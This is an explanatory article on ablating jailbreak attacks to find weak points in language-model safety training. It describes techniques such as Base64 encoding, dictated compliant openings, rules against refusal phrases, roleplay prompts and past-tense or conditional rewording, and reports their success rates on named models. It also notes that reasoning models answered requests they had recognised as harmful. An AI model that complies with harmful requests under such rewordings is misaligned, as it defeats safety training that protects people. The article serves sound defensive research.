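# Ablating jailbreak attacks to find the weak points in safety training

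## What does it mean to ablate an attack, and what can it reveal?

A jailbreak attack is a change to a request, or to the start of the answer, that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. An attack may set the request in a fictional scene, encode it, or dictate how the answer begins. Attack ablation is a way to find out why an attack works. A researcher removes or replaces one part of a successful attack, keeps the rest fixed, and tests whether the attack still works.

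Researchers ablate attacks mainly to find weak points in safety training. If a model stops refusing when a request is reworded but remains just as harmful, the training has probably tied refusal to the wording. Safety training is called shallow when its effect depends on a narrow cue, such as the phrasing of the request or the first few words of the answer.

Two other methods complement ablation. The first uses counterfactual prompts, pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature, such as tense or harmful aim. The second is interpretability research, which examines the numbers a model computes as it produces a refusal or an answer.

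### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, which is called pretraining. The model learns to refuse harmful requests reliably in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model requests paired with good responses and adjust it to make those responses more probable. The good response to a harmful request is a refusal. In preference training, each request comes with two responses, one marked as better, and developers adjust the model to make the better one more probable relative to the other. For a harmful request, the better response can be a refusal and the worse one a harmful answer.

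Safety is only one part of a large training process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the published recipe of the open model Olmo 3, used 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150 thousand preference pairs, with safety examples mixed in among chat, coding and tool use. The source of the refusals also matters. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), preference training towards human-written refusals made a model refuse too much and forget other skills, because the model would rarely have produced such sentences itself. Training towards refusals that the model had generated avoided both problems.

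Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring system rewards the good ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used it. In the company's earlier method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, which made the apparent intent of the request decisive. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, fully answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a slightly more suspicious phrasing that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

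In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse by three methods: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and preference training. The training method changed how the models computed refusal. A weak point found in one model may therefore be missing from another that refuses the same requests.

### Taking the prompt apart

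In an early definition that is still useful, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic response to a prompt P that the model refuses. P′ usually differs from P in many ways at once. It may be longer, assign the model a character, set rules for the format and adopt a different tone. A successful attack shows that the combination worked, but not which of the changes contributed, and some may have had no effect.

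Suppose a library has trained its chat assistant never to give away the ending of a novel. A reader finds a message that gets the assistant to reveal endings anyway. It consists of a friendly greeting, a claim to be proofreading the book, and a request for the plot as a numbered list. The library tries several versions of the message on 100 novels.

| Version of the message | Endings revealed, out of 100 |
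|---|---|
| Plain question | 5 |
| Question with greeting | 5 |
| Question with proofreading claim | 12 |
| Question with list format | 8 |
| Question with claim and list format | 80 |
| Question with greeting, claim and list format (the full attack) | 80 |

Removing the greeting from the full attack does not lower the score, so the greeting is unnecessary. Removing the claim would lower the score from 80 to about 8, so the claim is necessary for most of this attack's effect, though a different attack might succeed without such a claim. To test whether a part is sufficient, the library adds it to the plain question and checks whether the score rises. Neither the claim nor the list format is anywhere near sufficient alone.

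What does the damage is the combination. Researchers call the extent to which two parts together do more, or less, than the sum of their separate effects an interaction. With s for the number of endings revealed, it is

s(both) − s(claim only) − s(list only) + s(neither) = 80 − 12 − 8 + 5 = 65.

Had the two parts simply added up, the claim would have contributed 7 endings and the list format 3, for a total of 15.

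Interactions can also hide a part that matters. Suppose instead that the claim alone reveals 80 endings, the list format alone reveals 80, and the two together still reveal 80, an interaction of −75. Removing either one from the full prompt changes nothing, so a researcher who removes only one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Ruling this out requires testing the parts in combination, and the number of versions doubles with each added part, from 8 for three parts to 1,024 for ten. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested all eight combinations for prompts with three parts and repeated each on matched harmless requests to check that the model still gave useful answers.

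Removing part of an attack also makes the message shorter. If the library deletes the proofreading claim and the attack fails, perhaps any extra sentence would have worked as well as the claim did. The library can check this by replacing the claim with an equally long one about gardening, which is why ablation includes replacement as well as removal.

Even a clean ablation result on one model may not hold for others. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three separate pretraining runs on each set and the same safety training throughout. They measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Across prompts, failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from separate runs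 on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 27% of comparisons between separate runs on the same data, compared with 67% when only the order of the later training examples changed. These models have a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and nobody has repeated the experiment at full size. The results are still a reason to distrust general conclusions about safety training that rest on one attack and one model.

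### Taking the computation apart

Ablating the prompt tests the model only through its inputs and outputs. A researcher can also ablate part of the model's internal computation.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates what the model has computed so far about every token. An activation is the vector of numbers computed for one token at one layer. A chat template surrounds the user's message with fixed tokens that separate the messages and mark who is speaking, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The template's last tokens cue the model to begin the assistant's turn. They are useful to researchers because they are identical for every request and the model processes them immediately before it generates its first word.

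The crudest intervention is to set some activations to zero and see what breaks. This removes all the information those activations carried, including the text's language and subject. Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which would go as follows for the library's assistant.

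1. Run the plain question, which the assistant refuses, and save its activations.
2. Run the full attack, which gets the ending.
3. Run the attack again, but overwrite the activations at one layer, at the template's last tokens, with the saved ones.
4. See whether the refusal returns, then repeat for other layers and positions.

If the refusal returns, the saved activations were sufficient to restore it. Copying activations from the attack into the plain question tests necessity. If the refusal breaks down, it depended on the activations that the researcher overwrote. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree, for the same reason that single removals gave misleading results for the library. If refusal needs two components together, restoring one does nothing, but damaging either one breaks the refusal. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the refusal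 back, and damaging one has no effect. Models also contain backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where other components compensated for about 70% of what the model lost when researchers disabled the original.

Patching requires deciding which tokens in the attack correspond to which tokens in the plain request, which is difficult because the attack is often many times longer. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) stretch or thin out the plain request until the lengths match, and pair the template's tokens one to one. Oddly, pairing the request's tokens at random worked about as well. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem by patching only the template tokens that introduce the answer.

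An activation is also hard to interpret because its thousands of numbers represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. One feature might be active after requests for computer code, and another after requests for something illegal. Researchers can then patch one feature without changing the rest of the activation. They can also work with a single direction in activation space, such as the refusal direction, which makes the model refuse more when added and less when removed.

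Feature labels may be wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder finds one compact description of the activations, which may not be the only one, and that a label that predicts when a feature is active does not establish what the feature causes. In a case study by Kumar and Ahuja, for example, the last change needed to bring back a refusal strengthened a feature that seemed to stand for harmless questions. They concluded that they had probably misread the feature.

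Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence can show. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. If changing those activations changes refusal, then they influence it under the conditions tested, but they may not be the mechanism of refusal, and the finding may not hold for new attacks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several results together before anyone claims to have found a mechanism: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples the researchers had not used.

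### Deciding whether an attack worked

Each of these experiments measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge can be a person. Wei and colleagues, for example, labelled thousands of outputs by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear. Most researchers now automate the judging in one of three ways.

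Searching responses for refusal phrases takes the least compute of the ways to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored about 215,000 responses this way, counting an attack as successful if the response was at least ten characters long, was not an error or block message, and contained none of 30 phrases. This method counts a refusal in unusual words as a success, and a response that apologises but then complies as a refusal.

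A second model can act as judge instead. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The best, JADES, divides the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set of responses and 95.2% of another, though each set came from a group that had also designed one of the six judges. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, matched the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but people agreed with it on only 64.7% of the responses it called successes.

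Errors of this size can obscure the quantity being measured. Chang and colleagues measured an average non-refusal rate of 0.528 with their main judge, but an audit of its labels lowered the figure to 0.278. Comparisons between versions of an attack are more reliable than absolute rates if the judge makes errors equally often on each version. Error rates may differ between versions when part of the attack changes the style of the response, such as a demand for a list.

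Even a judge model is slow for internal experiments, because a single explanation can involve thousands of candidate patches. Kumar and Ahuja therefore check only whether the patched model's first output token matches the one it produced when it refused. This check fails when a refusal and a harmful answer start with the same token. They found this overlap in 10.0% of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5.5% on Gemma-2-2B, concentrated in a few kinds of attack, including one that lets the model refuse and then asks for a second answer. On 50 cases, a judge that read whole responses ranked their method and competing methods in the same order as the first-token check did.

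### When a repair generalizes

The easiest way to repair a weak point is to train the model on the attack that exposed it. Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023 that had apparently been trained against harmful roleplay. Every roleplay attack they tried failed, but the model also refused a harmless control request under the same roleplay prompts. For each of their 32 harmful test prompts, at least one of their other attacks still worked.

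That old result shows both ways a repair can fail. Held-out attacks, meaning kinds of attack that nobody used to design or train the repair, succeeded against the model. The model also refused harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Below, a repair generalizes if it stops held-out attacks without a large rise in over-refusal. The hardest version of this test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Wei and colleagues used a mild form of adaptation when they picked the best of a fixed list of attacks for each prompt.

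The test has to measure over-refusal because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B supervised safety training in many languages. Attack success on their multilingual test fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but refusals of closely matched harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Preference training afterwards lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. The test requests came from the same template method as the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about held-out attacks.

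No threshold separates a large rise in refusals from a tolerable one, and the size of the rise can depend on which harmless requests are used. After both stages of the same training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.3% of the matched harmless requests, up from 4.5%. On OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. However, Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests to be harmful, and reviewers of the team's own harmless requests agreed with the harmless label only 65% of the time.

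## What did the first attack ablations show?

Wei and colleagues ran the first systematic ablations of jailbreak attacks in April and May 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Newer models have replaced all three, so the success rates are out of date. Wei and colleagues' two explanations for jailbreaks have lasted much longer, and their data are simple enough to recheck by hand.

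Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompt formats, including the plain request and several ablated attacks, on each of 32 harmful requests. They took 16 of the requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's records of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They then tested the three best attacks on 317 more requests that GPT-4 had written, and did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. They labelled about 5,500 outputs, counting an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and on topic, whatever its quality.

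### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues called their first explanation competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make these objectives conflict. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. Training discourages the model from refusing that instruction because it is harmless in itself. Once the model has agreed, a refusal is very unlikely to come next, judging by the pretraining text, so the model answers the request.

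They traced the conflict to the quantity that training maximizes. In the method OpenAI published for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 builds, that quantity is roughly

reward from human preferences − penalty for moving away from the starting model + fit to pretraining text.

Only the reward favours refusals. The other two terms favour what the model learned earlier, so even successful safety training is a compromise.

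The second explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, GPT-4 learned Base64, a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols, during pretraining. Its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in Base64, so the model can follow such a request without having learned to refuse it. Researchers still use both explanations to classify attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

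### Changing one part at a time

Wei and colleagues ablated three attacks. The first asked the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, and they replaced those words with a neutral greeting. The second gave the model rules that forbade common refusal phrases, and they inverted the rules to encourage such phrases. The third encoded the request in Base64 and asked for an encoded answer, and they encoded only the request or only the answer. The table shows their published rates converted into counts.

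| Version of the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliant opening | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Neutral opening | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Inverted rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded request and answer | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Encoded request only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded answer only | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Harmful answers obtained, out of 32 requests.*

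On GPT-4, the compliant opening worked on 22% of requests and the neutral one on 6%. The rules against refusal phrases worked on 25% and the inverted rules on none. Wei and colleagues concluded that the content of the opening and of the rules mattered, not just the presence of extra instructions. But neither replacement is a perfect control, because the neutral greeting was much shorter than some of the openings they used and the inverted rules encouraged refusal.

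In real data, encoding both the request and the answer succeeded more often than their separate effects would predict. The combined attack worked on 34% of requests, compared with 9% when only the request was encoded, 6% when only the answer was encoded, and 3% when neither was. The plain request succeeded once, encoding the request added 2 successes, and encoding the answer added 1. If these effects simply added up, the combined attack would have succeeded 4 times. It succeeded 11 times, and the difference of 7 is the interaction. If each encoding instead multiplied the odds of success, the prediction would be about 6, still well below 11. The gap was wider on Claude v1.3, with 1 success predicted and 12 observed.

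When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 refused 31. These counts do not fit the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which encoding a request is enough to avoid a refusal because the model never learned to refuse encoded requests. Safety training carried over to Base64 in most cases, but it failed far more often when the answer was encoded too. Wei and colleagues suggested that the first part of an answer influences whether the model refuses, and that encoding it disrupts this influence in much the same way as requesting a particular opening. The Base64 attack, their main example of mismatched generalization, may therefore owe much of its strength to how the answer begins. Later experiments examined the importance of the opening directly.

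Another comparison in the same data works as an ablation of position. One popular roleplay prompt got no harmful answers from GPT-4 when it was in the user's message. When Wei and colleagues moved it to the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, they got 17 harmful answers out of 32.

The most successful attacks combined several parts. One that joined the compliant opening, the rules and the encoding with constraints on style and format succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues suspected that combinations would be the hardest attacks to defend against, but their data do not show that the parts of these larger attacks reinforced each other. On GPT-4, the separate effects of the opening, the rules and the encoding add up to 24 successes, but the three together produced 18. On Claude v1.3, the separate effects add up to 17, and the combination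 produced 21. Wei and colleagues did not test these parts in pairs, so their data cannot show which parts helped or hindered each other. The 2026 ablation of roleplay prompts did test pairs, but of different parts.

### How much can 32 requests show?

Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally effective. On GPT-4, the compliant opening succeeded 7 times and the neutral opening twice. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15 for that difference, which is weak evidence. The rules succeeded 8 times and the inverted rules never did, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Comparing the rules with the plain request, which succeeded once, gives about 0.03.

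Fisher's test treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, but Wei and colleagues used the same 32 requests throughout. A paired test would be better, because it uses only the requests on which the two versions gave different results. For the rules, the paired p-value is about 0.008. For the openings, it depends on how many of the neutral greeting's 2 successes were among the 7 requests on which the compliant opening worked. The p-value is 0.06 if both were and 0.18 if neither was, but the overlap can't be determined from the published totals.

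The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are better evidence that the opening matters. On that model, the compliant opening succeeded 9 times and the neutral one once, which gives an unpaired p-value of about 0.01. Claude v1.3 refused every request with either opening, so its results don't show whether the opening matters.

Interactions are even harder to measure, because each one combines the random error of four counts. GPT-4's interaction is 7, with a rough 95% interval of 0 to 14 if the four counts are independent. Claude v1.3's interaction of 11 is more clearly above zero.

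On the original 32 requests, adding more constraints to a four-part combination appeared to raise its success on GPT-4 from 69% to 94%. On the larger set of 317 requests, the attacks without and with the extra constraints succeeded 86% and 93% of the time. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

Small samples remain a problem. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, with combinations of three parts: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. They reported that success rose from 14.3% with the table alone to 71.4% with all three, and took this as support for mismatched generalization. Those percentages represent 1 and 5 successes across seven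 categories of harm, and an unpaired test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10. The table and self-rating together also succeeded in 5 of the 7 categories, so adding the persona did not raise the success rate. Shida and colleagues did not report results for the self-rating or the persona alone, so readers cannot calculate the interaction behind their claim that the parts work in synergy.

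### The roleplay repair in Claude v1.3

Early evidence on targeted repair comes from Claude v1.3, which was apparently trained against roleplay attacks but remained open to other kinds. The most effective roleplay prompt succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. In the full results of Wei and colleagues, the only roleplay prompt that worked on Claude asked for a rant before the real answer, and it succeeded on 3 requests.

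Other attacks did much better. Splitting up the sensitive words in a request worked on 19 of the 32, and hiding the request among unrelated tasks worked on 15. The best combination worked on 27. At least one of the three attacks tested on the 317 further requests worked on 99% of them, even though one of the three, a roleplay prompt, never worked on Claude. Wei and colleagues concluded that targeted training is not enough.

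That conclusion is sound, but the comparison cannot show how far the repair generalized. Claude v1.3 also resisted prompts that dictated the opening of the answer and prompts that asked for an encyclopedia article, which succeeded on 7 and 12 requests respectively on GPT-4. Training against roleplay may have helped there, since popular roleplay prompts also dictate how the answer begins. Testing this would have required the same model before and after the repair, but Wei and colleagues had access only to the finished model. The evidence of over-refusal is also thin, since it comes from a single harmless question about unicorns, which Claude failed to answer under two of the four roleplay prompts.

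In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 56 attack techniques on 32 open models and found that roleplay was still among the most effective.

### Does scale help?

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, which does not change with size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make sense of Base64, and 29 of its 32 outputs were neither refusals nor harmful answers. GPT-4 understood Base64 and could be attacked with it. They suggested that a future GPT-5 might likewise follow requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 handled unreliably.

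The same data also show the opposite trend, with some roleplay prompts working less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best one fell from 31 successes in 32 requests to 24, and another fell from 21 to 0. Neither trend isolates the effect of scale, because GPT-4 had also received more safety training.

The forecast about ciphers was right. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can now learn new ciphers without extra training, and that their safety training weakens or fails when they use these ciphers. Earlier, in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), attacks with ciphers and rare languages often got past refusal but produced poor answers, so their success rates overstated how useful the answers were. That limitation is likely to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier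 Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using a set of attacks that included Base64.

Later work on size mostly supports Wei and colleagues, but suggests that size can make safety training more effective. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mainly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. When Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more computing power to become robust, and they often resisted a new type of attack better.

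The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models, as distinct from larger ones, are harder to attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. Success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They predicted that human attackers would become less effective as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Its data came from a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules.

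Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers that reworded harmful requests, while many of the competition's most successful attacks hid instructions in documents or web pages that an agent would read. Developers may have put more effort into the safety of their more capable models, which would make capability look more protective than it is. Panfilov and colleagues had no public measure of that effort. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to attack than their capability predicted, and the researchers attributed this to heavy safety training.

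The UK AI Security Institute also explained the differences it found in terms of effort. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked across many biological requests on one leading system, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. They eventually found such an attack on every system they tested.

### Safety mechanisms as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues argued that if scale is not enough, safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will not recognise a harmful request written in it. Rivasseau's ciphers got past commercial filters for this reason. The argument is convincing for filters that detect harmful content, but a filter could also reject any text it cannot decode, though this would block harmless code and data too. Another option is to screen the model's activations, since the model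 has already decoded the text.

Covering many kinds of attack with several independent defences may matter more than making the defences as sophisticated as the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known attacks into 67 reusable parts and tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations on four current systems. They looked for combinations that succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The expert-designed combinations included 385 of these for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Combinations are still a serious weakness, as Wei and colleagues suspected in 2023, but developers can defend against a wide range of them. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning and the answer. Their tests cannot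 distinguish the effect of such checks from that of safety training, and they left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses.

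## Does refusal depend on what is asked or on how it is worded?

Wei and colleagues ablated attacks that changed prompts conspicuously, by encoding them or adding rules. Much smaller changes can also determine whether a model refuses. In 2024, rewording a harmful request from the present tense to the past was often enough to get a leading model to answer.

Researchers use counterfactual prompts to test whether refusal depends on a request's aim or its wording. They can keep the harmful aim and change the wording to see whether the model still refuses. They can also make the aim harmless and keep the wording nearly the same to see whether the model refuses requests that only resemble harmful ones. For example, the library's assistant must never reveal how a novel ends, so it should refuse both "Tell me how the novel ends" and "How did the novel end?" It should answer "Tell me how the novel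 begins", even though that is worded like the first request.

Comparing requests with different aims is not enough on its own, and neither is comparing different wordings of the same request. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer with a request for help managing the employer's money honestly. A model could tell these two apart from the name of the crime alone, so refusing only the first is weak evidence that it recognised the aim.

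### The past-tense attack

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. It counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful. It then repeated the experiment with the future tense. All the models attacked are now out of date.

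| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

*Attack success rate in percent, with up to 20 rewordings per request.*

Under a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, the past-tense attack success rates fell to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still far above those for direct requests.

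Any attack looks stronger when it is given 20 attempts instead of one. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). A direct request with a 1% chance per attempt would therefore succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 18% of the time. It is fairer to compare single attempts. On GPT-4o, requests reworded in the past tense succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 1% for direct requests.

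The requests differed in difficulty. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success on every request, then by the same formula 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all 100 requests, but 12 still failed. For most models, the attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to cause a refusal in any tense.

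The future-tense control used the same rewording model and number of attempts as the past-tense attack, and both phrased requests as questions, so none of these can explain why the past tense did better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events than past ones, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

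The control leaves open how much of the overall rise came from tense. The direct requests were commands and both rewordings were questions, but there was no present-tense question to compare them with. On GPT-4o, the future tense alone raised success by 60 points. (The paper's appendix also prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, so readers cannot check how closely the two matched.)

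Rewording may also change what the user is asking for. A command to write a harmful social media post becomes a question about how people wrote such posts, which a model can answer without writing one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stopped refusing when asked to explain a topic instead of producing usable material about it. Some past-tense successes may therefore reflect a reasonable distinction between explaining and assisting. The past-tense attack struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

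OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were almost as vulnerable as GPT-4o. In summaries of that reasoning, the model often acknowledged that a request might be harmful but went on to answer because the question was historical. The answers tended to be less specific, and the stricter judge rated the attack successful on 50% of requests for both models. OpenAI's filters, which screened requests before they reached o1, blocked 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones, so they also depended on wording.

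### Training against the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair the weakness. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in four proportions and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

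| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% appears to come from all 100 requests, because other judges gave the untrained model rates of 47% and 73%, which are impossible with only 50 requests. The difference is still too large for the choice of requests to explain. A small share of refusals removed most of the weakness with little downside. A larger share removed nearly all of it but made the model refuse between a fifth and three fifths of harmless requests.

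The repair worked on new topics, since the test requests were not in the training data. It is unknown whether it also works on new wordings, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained and tested on the same kind of rewording. They did not test the repaired models on the future tense, which had succeeded on 25% of requests before the repair. They also did not measure refusals of harmless questions about the past, which such training seems most likely to make models wrongly refuse.

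### Grammar in newer models

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) added the missing present-tense question in *Mood Matters*. They rewrote the 100 JailbreakBench commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested them on 16 open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if a judge model rated at least one answer harmful. Rewriting commands as present-tense questions raised the success rate, and putting those questions in the past tense raised it further. Both changes therefore contributed to the 2024 results.

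All 16 models were most vulnerable to the conditional form, which presents the request as a hypothetical, and less vulnerable to changes in tense. Compared with commands, the conditional raised the attack success rate by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B), and larger models were not reliably safer. Klerings and colleagues had a language model write the variants and checked samples by hand for correct grammar. Making a request hypothetical can easily change its meaning, which may complicate these results as it does the past-tense ones.

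They suspected that the training data were the cause. In the data for three families of open models, between 59% and 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the family and the stage of training. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B from its pretrained state three times: without safety examples, with safety examples phrased as commands, and with safety examples in varied forms.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
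|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Question, present | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive voice | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Abstract noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

*Attack success rate in percent, with ten attempts per request.*

The first column matters as a baseline because harmful commands got fewer answers than most other forms even without safety examples. Refusal trained on commands carried over to other forms, but to very different degrees. Relative to the baseline, this training cut success by 45% for present-tense questions and 47% for future-tense ones, but by only 33% for past-tense questions and 6% for conditionals.

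Training on varied examples reduced the worst attack success rate from 85% to 8%, but attack success on plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues attribute the rise to having fewer safety examples phrased as commands while the rest of the training data still rewarded obeying commands. The training included every form used in the test, so this repair, like the past-tense one, shows that a model can learn to refuse the wordings it was trained on. General abilities held up, but the comparison did not include over-refusal.

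Klerings and colleagues found evidence against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's guess that models represent the past and present tenses differently, so that refusal learned in one does not carry over to the other. They built a simple classifier that used a model's activations to separate harmful commands from harmless ones, and it worked about as well on requests in every other form. Its accuracy was only around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it did not drop on the forms that got past refusal.

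A grammar-related sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B was more active on commands. Strengthening it turned every harmful answer tested into a refusal, while strengthening random features did so 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also caused refusals for about half to two thirds of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Three models refused at most 1% of everyday commands, so phrasing a request as a command is not enough to cause a refusal. Refusal seems to require some sign of harm, which is more likely to trigger a refusal when the request is a command.

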